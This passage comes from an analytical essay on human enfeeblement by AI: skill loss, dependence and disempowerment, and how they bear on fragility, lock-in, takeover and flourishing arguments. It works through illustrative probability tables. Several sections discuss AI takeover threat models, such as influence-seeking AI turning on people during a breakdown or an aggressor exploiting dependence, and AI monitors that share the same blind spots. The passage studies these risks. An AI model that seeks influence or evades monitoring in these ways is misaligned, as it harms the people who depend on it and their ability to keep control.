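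According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, some parts of a good life have a level below which no gain elsewhere automatically compensates. Its examples are coercion and the loss of health, irreplaceable relationships or a stable planet, but not the loss of skill. Krook makes a similar claim about autonomy, that nothing can compensate for its loss. If a life without self-direction were worth almost nothing, $w$ would be close to 1 and premise 5 would be secure.

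But that view has the repugnant implication that the lives of small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities are almost worthless, because they direct little of their own lives. Hardly anyone believes this. A defender could reply that the loss lies in what humanity as a whole would fail to do, such as make its own discoveries and choose its own future, and not in how well each person's life goes. This reply avoids the implication but requires the further claim that such collective achievements account for most of the value of the future.

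The loss might also not be permanent. As in a lock-in, people could ask the AI to teach them what they had lost, so the loss would last only if almost nobody ever wanted to learn. Contentment could keep people from wanting to for a long time. But if one person in a thousand still practiced difficult skills for pleasure, a world of eight billion people would have eight million of them, and meeting one could be enough to interest someone else in learning.

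## Which combinations of losses are enough?

Skill loss, dependence and disempowerment can each be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. The table shows which of the four arguments each combination supports. Each argument also requires a condition other than a loss, such as an AI failure or an aggressor, which is given at the head of its column.

| Losses | Fragility, if AI fails widely | Lock-in, if the course is wrong | Takeover, if there is an aggressor | Flourishing, if a good life largely consists in using one's abilities |
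| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | No | No |
| Skill loss | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dependence | No | No | No | No |
| Disempowerment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill loss and dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill loss and disempowerment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence and disempowerment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People could still be in danger when the answer is "no". An AI far superior to humanity could overpower people who had lost nothing, but enfeeblement would not be the cause of their defeat.

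One can find the smallest set of losses that is enough for an argument by starting with all three and removing one at a time until the argument no longer holds.

- Fragility needs skill loss and dependence together.
- Lock-in needs either skill loss or disempowerment.
- Takeover needs either disempowerment alone or skill loss and dependence together.
- Flourishing needs either skill loss or disempowerment.

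The usual form of enfeeblement, skill loss combined with dependence, is therefore enough to support all four arguments, even in a country where people still vote and hold every office. Disempowerment is enough to support three of them, even if nobody has lost any skills. Dependence supports none of them unless people have also lost skill or power.

### The disputed cells

Without dependence, a wide AI failure would stop nothing that people need, so the fragility argument would fail. The argument may not also need skill loss. Delta's trouble after the CrowdStrike update came from too few staff, not from lost skill. If AI-run farms fed far more people than human farmers could, a failure would kill many of them even if everyone still knew how to farm well.

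Dependence alone can therefore cause a collapse. But the survivors would still know how to farm, treat water and teach, so they would probably rebuild, and the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe. Dependence is more dangerous when combined with lost knowledge, as in a society that, in Rohde's words, "no longer knows how to sustain what it still depends on".

Disempowerment does not strengthen the fragility argument. A failure might even help people who had lost power but kept their skills, because it would stop the machines that had replaced them.

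Skill loss is enough for lock-in only if laypeople can't see the mistake. Suppose AI does all the research on the long-term effects of food additives, and nobody else knows how. If the AI stopped tomorrow, everyone would eat as before, and people could replace it whenever they liked. But if it had wrongly approved an additive that shortens lives by two years, they would see no reason to replace it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people who take AI advice on money, careers and relationships may lose both practical skills and the ability to recognise when the advice is inappropriate. Even so, the mistake about the additive would be permanent only if no other AI reported it and nobody ever relearned the subject, so this is one of the weaker entries in the table.

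Disempowerment alone is enough for lock-in, because people who can see a mistake but have no say can't correct it. This differs from the usual argument about lost competence, but the outcome is the same. Dependence alone is not enough, because people who still have skill and power can plan a withdrawal from AI and train for it first. Even if every available AI had the same flaw, they could build one without it.

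The takeover column depends on what people can still do when they discover the attempt. People who had lost only their skills might discover it late, but they would still hold their jobs and could switch the AI off without going hungry. The strikers who helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in 1920 did not need expert skills. People who had become dependent but kept their skills could switch the AI off and run essential services by hand, though badly. People with both losses would keep the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so could cut off their food and water, and an aggressor could take advantage of that.

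Disempowerment alone is enough for catastrophe, because people who no longer hold the relevant posts can't refuse an order or shut the system down, whatever they know. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people could end up in this position. They give a very advanced system a high-stakes role with broad permissions because the benefits are large, and restricting it later becomes undesirable or too difficult.

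For flourishing, the answer depends on which abilities matter most. Krook puts autonomy first, and disempowerment removes much of it. Rousse sees a greater danger in people ceasing to care, which is skill loss if caring is a set of skills. Dependence alone removes neither autonomy nor caring, since someone who relies on AI for electricity can still vote and play the violin.

The eight combinations are not equally likely, because one loss tends to cause another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes much the same loop as the model by Park and colleagues, in which fading skills lead to more delegation and delegation makes skills fade further. Skill loss alone may therefore be only a stage on the way to the combination that supports every argument. Dependence can also lead to disempowerment, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example of citizens who live on state payments.

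A whole country is also unlikely to fit in one row, since its electricians might have kept their skills while its accountants had lost theirs. Even one person might fit different rows for different tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experts rely too much on AI in areas slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. Anyone using the table therefore has to ask which functions and people an argument is about.

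### Four different futures

Each of the four arguments assumes a different future: AI fails, pursues the wrong end, is hostile, or works well. They are therefore not independent evidence for the same conclusion. For example, evidence that AI is becoming more reliable weakens the fragility argument but makes the future that the flourishing argument assumes more likely.

An invented example shows how much depends on each future. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI fails widely, a 15% chance that it pursues the wrong end, a 10% chance that it is hostile or serves a hostile group, and a 70% chance that it works well. The total chance of catastrophe is

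$$P(C) = \sum_i P(F_i)\,P(C \mid F_i)$$

where $F_i$ is one of the four futures and $P(C \mid F_i)$ is the chance of catastrophe in that future. The table compares a capable population with an enfeebled one, which has lost skills and become dependent.

| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of catastrophe, capable | Chance of catastrophe, enfeebled | Added to total, capable | Added to total, enfeebled |
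| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI fails widely | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.05% | 1% |
| AI pursues the wrong end | 15% | 20% | 60% | 3% | 9% |
| AI is hostile | 10% | 40% | 55% | 4% | 5.5% |
| AI works well | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 7.05% | 15.5% |

Enfeeblement slightly more than doubles the risk here, adding 8.45 percentage points. Six of those points come from the future in which AI pursues the wrong goal. Enfeeblement makes a catastrophe twenty times as likely if AI fails, but that future adds less than one point because such a failure is unlikely.

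These figures leave out the flourishing argument. If lost flourishing counts as a catastrophe whenever AI works well, the last future adds 70 percentage points to the enfeebled population's total, raising it from 15.5% to 85.5%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still differ by 70 points if they disagree about what makes a life good and how much of the value of humanity's future depends on people using their abilities.

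The value premise matters even to people who doubt it. If someone thought it had a 12% chance of being true, it would add 8.4 points to the total, about as much as enfeeblement adds through the other three arguments combined. This calculation treats doubt about values like doubt about facts, an approach some philosophers reject.

Someone who accepts the premise might think that even 85.5% is too low. An enfeebled population has stopped using many of its abilities in all four futures, so if that loss were always permanent, the total would be 100%. The example counts the loss only in the future where AI works well, on the assumption that people who got through a failure, a mistake or an attack would have had to relearn much of what they had lost.

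Accepting the value premise also reverses the apparent effect of making AI safer. Suppose developers reduce the chance that AI pursues the wrong end from 15% to 5% and the chance that it is hostile from 10% to 5%, raising the chance that it works well to 85%. The enfeebled population's risk then falls from 15.5% to 6.75% without the premise, but rises from 85.5% to 91.75% with it, because there are more futures in which machines look after people who do little for themselves.

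It would be absurd to prefer dangerous AI for this reason. Most people who accept the flourishing argument would still think extinction much worse than a comfortable life without skill. The calculation can't reflect this because it counts every catastrophe as equally bad. A better comparison would weight each outcome by how much value it destroys, as Greaves's test does. The flourishing argument would then probably contribute much less than the 70 points suggest.

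### Why the numbers are not estimates

Nobody has the data to estimate the inputs. Kasirzadeh notes that numerical methods rely on data that can be scarce or unreliable for unprecedented risks. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and they warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. For instance, we learn little about whether a hidden mistake would last for centuries by measuring how much skill programmers lose.

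The total is also sensitive to some of the inputs. Suppose that AI systems often report one another's mistakes, so that an enfeebled population on the wrong course has a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 60%. The population's total then falls to 11%, and enfeeblement adds about 4 percentage points instead of 8.45.

The table also simplifies by giving each future the same probability for both populations. A weakened population might tempt an aggressor who would have left a capable one alone. If enfeeblement raised the chance of a hostile future from 10% to 15%, and lowered the chance of the good one by the same amount, the enfeebled population's total would be 18.25%. The futures can also overlap. In Christiano's account of takeover, AI systems that seek influence turn on people during a widespread breakdown, which would belong in two rows of the table.

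People may also change what they do because of a forecast. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A forecast that nobody will need human doctors could similarly come true by leaving medical schools without students. But a forecast of helplessness could lead a government to keep some hospitals training doctors without AI, and so prevent what was predicted. Invented numbers are useful for finding which premises matter most, but they can't show which of these reactions people would have.

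### How enfeeblement could make other dangers worse

Critch and Krueger raise a possibility that none of the four arguments covers. They suggest that if enfeeblement impairs the decisions of people and institutions, they might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Nuclear weapons and laboratories that can make dangerous viruses are obvious candidates. Such mismanagement could make an existential catastrophe more likely, even one whose direct cause had nothing to do with AI.

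A small change in annual risk could matter a great deal over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such technologies have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. Over a century, the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

If mismanagement doubled the annual risk to 0.2%, the risk over a century would rise to about 18.1%. That increase is slightly larger than the combined increase that enfeeblement caused through fragility, lock-in and takeover in the earlier example, and it could happen even if AI always worked well.

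This claim requires people to have lost skills but kept some power, since people who don't control a weapon can't mismanage it. One objection is that AI could manage such technologies better. Critch and Krueger themselves think safe AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. If AI halved the annual risk of catastrophe while deskilling doubled it, the effects would cancel out.

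But people might refuse to hand over to AI the technologies that are most dangerous to mismanage. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There are good reasons for this, but the people who make that decision then need to keep their judgement even if they hand over most other work.

Enfeeblement could also make an AI system that people can live with too dangerous for them, even if the system itself doesn't change. Critch and Krueger discuss cases in which humanity becomes less able to control or survive the effects of a technology after it is deployed, and the technology does not adjust. Their example of a cause is a conflict that destroys resources or coordination, but skill loss could have the same effect. For example, an AI that runs a chemical plant might give workers an hour's warning of a dangerous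 leak. That may be plenty of time for an experienced crew but much too little for one that has never closed a valve by hand. A safety test from ten years earlier would then be misleading, even if every measurement of the machine was still correct.

The damage can multiply because people need skill both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. Sienicki and Sienicki treat prevention and recovery separately but point out that the same institutions may support both. If enfeeblement raised the chance of a global disaster from 10% to 15%, and doubled the chance that people would never recover from one, from 10% to 20%, the chance of a permanent loss would triple, from 1% to 3%.

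### When more reliable AI leaves people less prepared

Making AI more reliable, the obvious answer to the fragility argument, takes away the practice that people get when AI fails. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, occasional failures raised capability only 1.2-fold where people forgot slowly and AI could do a narrow range of tasks, but 11-fold where they forgot quickly and AI could do a wide range. Perfect reliability would therefore harm skills most in the societies that had handed the most tasks to AI.

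Introducing faults on purpose would be a poor way to make people practise because, as Bainbridge warned in 1983, operators would stop trusting the system. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

But people can practise without wrong answers from AI, for example on planned days without it. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers rejected that. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, the training would have to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

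Some workers may be keen to practise. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. Workers who have kept their skills know they could take over if necessary, and their skill gives them status.

Reliability can make lock-in worse too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the mistakes of more capable systems are harder to detect because their output is more convincing. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of its decisions and people catch half of the mistakes, so 0.5% of its decisions are uncorrected mistakes. A better AI is wrong in only 0.1%, but people catch just 5% of those mistakes, which leaves 0.095% uncorrected. The better AI is still much safer for everyday decisions. But if it makes a mistake that could ruin a society, people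 are ten times less likely to catch it.

Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously" would help with this. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is too large to control. But a product that reveals all its faults may look worse than a rival that hides them, so suppliers could be reluctant to follow the advice unless customers or regulators insisted.

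### When protection deepens dependence

AI systems that watch for attacks could help people resist a takeover, and in some fields there may be no good alternative to them. In May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury warned that the most advanced AI models already surpass skilled human practitioners in cyber capabilities, and work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale (discussed in *The AI Resilience Gap*, 2026). A bank that relied only on human defenders would keep their skills in use but might lose its customers' money.

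Once a bank can't defend itself without AI, though, it depends on AI for security as well as ordinary work. If the defending system fails, people may be unable to take over, however well trained they are. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends that financial firms treat AI like anything else their important services depend on. Firms already set limits on how much disruption each service can tolerate, and could apply the same limits to a loss of AI. This would show which services lack a fallback, but wouldn't provide one.

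Protective AI can also bring back correlated failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a fleet of identical AI monitors "inherits the monoculture it was meant to watch". Identical monitors all miss the same flaws. The paper recommends building monitors on different foundations instead of copying one.

It also finds, in a mathematical model, that better detection reduces harm that defenders can detect and reverse but increases harm that they can't. Defensive AI reduces the second kind only if defenders use it for prevention, for example to remove dangerous capabilities or set hard limits in advance. Such measures may also create less dependence, because nobody needs to monitor a system for something it can't do.

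The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two further conflicts. Research on AI for defence may speed up the development of AI for attack and so help the aggressors it was meant to stop. AI that analyses large streams of data to help a government understand its society could also help it watch and control its citizens. A country that protects itself against a rogue AI could thus make a coup by its own leaders easier.

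Remedies for disempowerment raise similar problems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A citizen's delegate might read every proposed law and negotiate on their behalf. The citizen would gain influence but get less practice in judging laws, and would depend on the delegate to notice problems. For Krook or Rousse, handing over that judgement could itself be part of the loss.

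Governments could limit AI's role directly by requiring human oversight, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI revenue to pay for human work. These measures would preserve both practice and power. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that they often mean losing some of the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the more reason companies have to evade them. If only some countries adopted such limits, the strongest economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps.

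Paying a few thousand specialists to stay in practice would be cheaper, but everyone else would depend on them. If they were the only people who could switch the AI off, or keep essential services running afterwards, they would be well placed to seize power themselves. Spreading the skills across rival institutions and replacing some of the specialists each year would reduce this danger, but would require training many more people.
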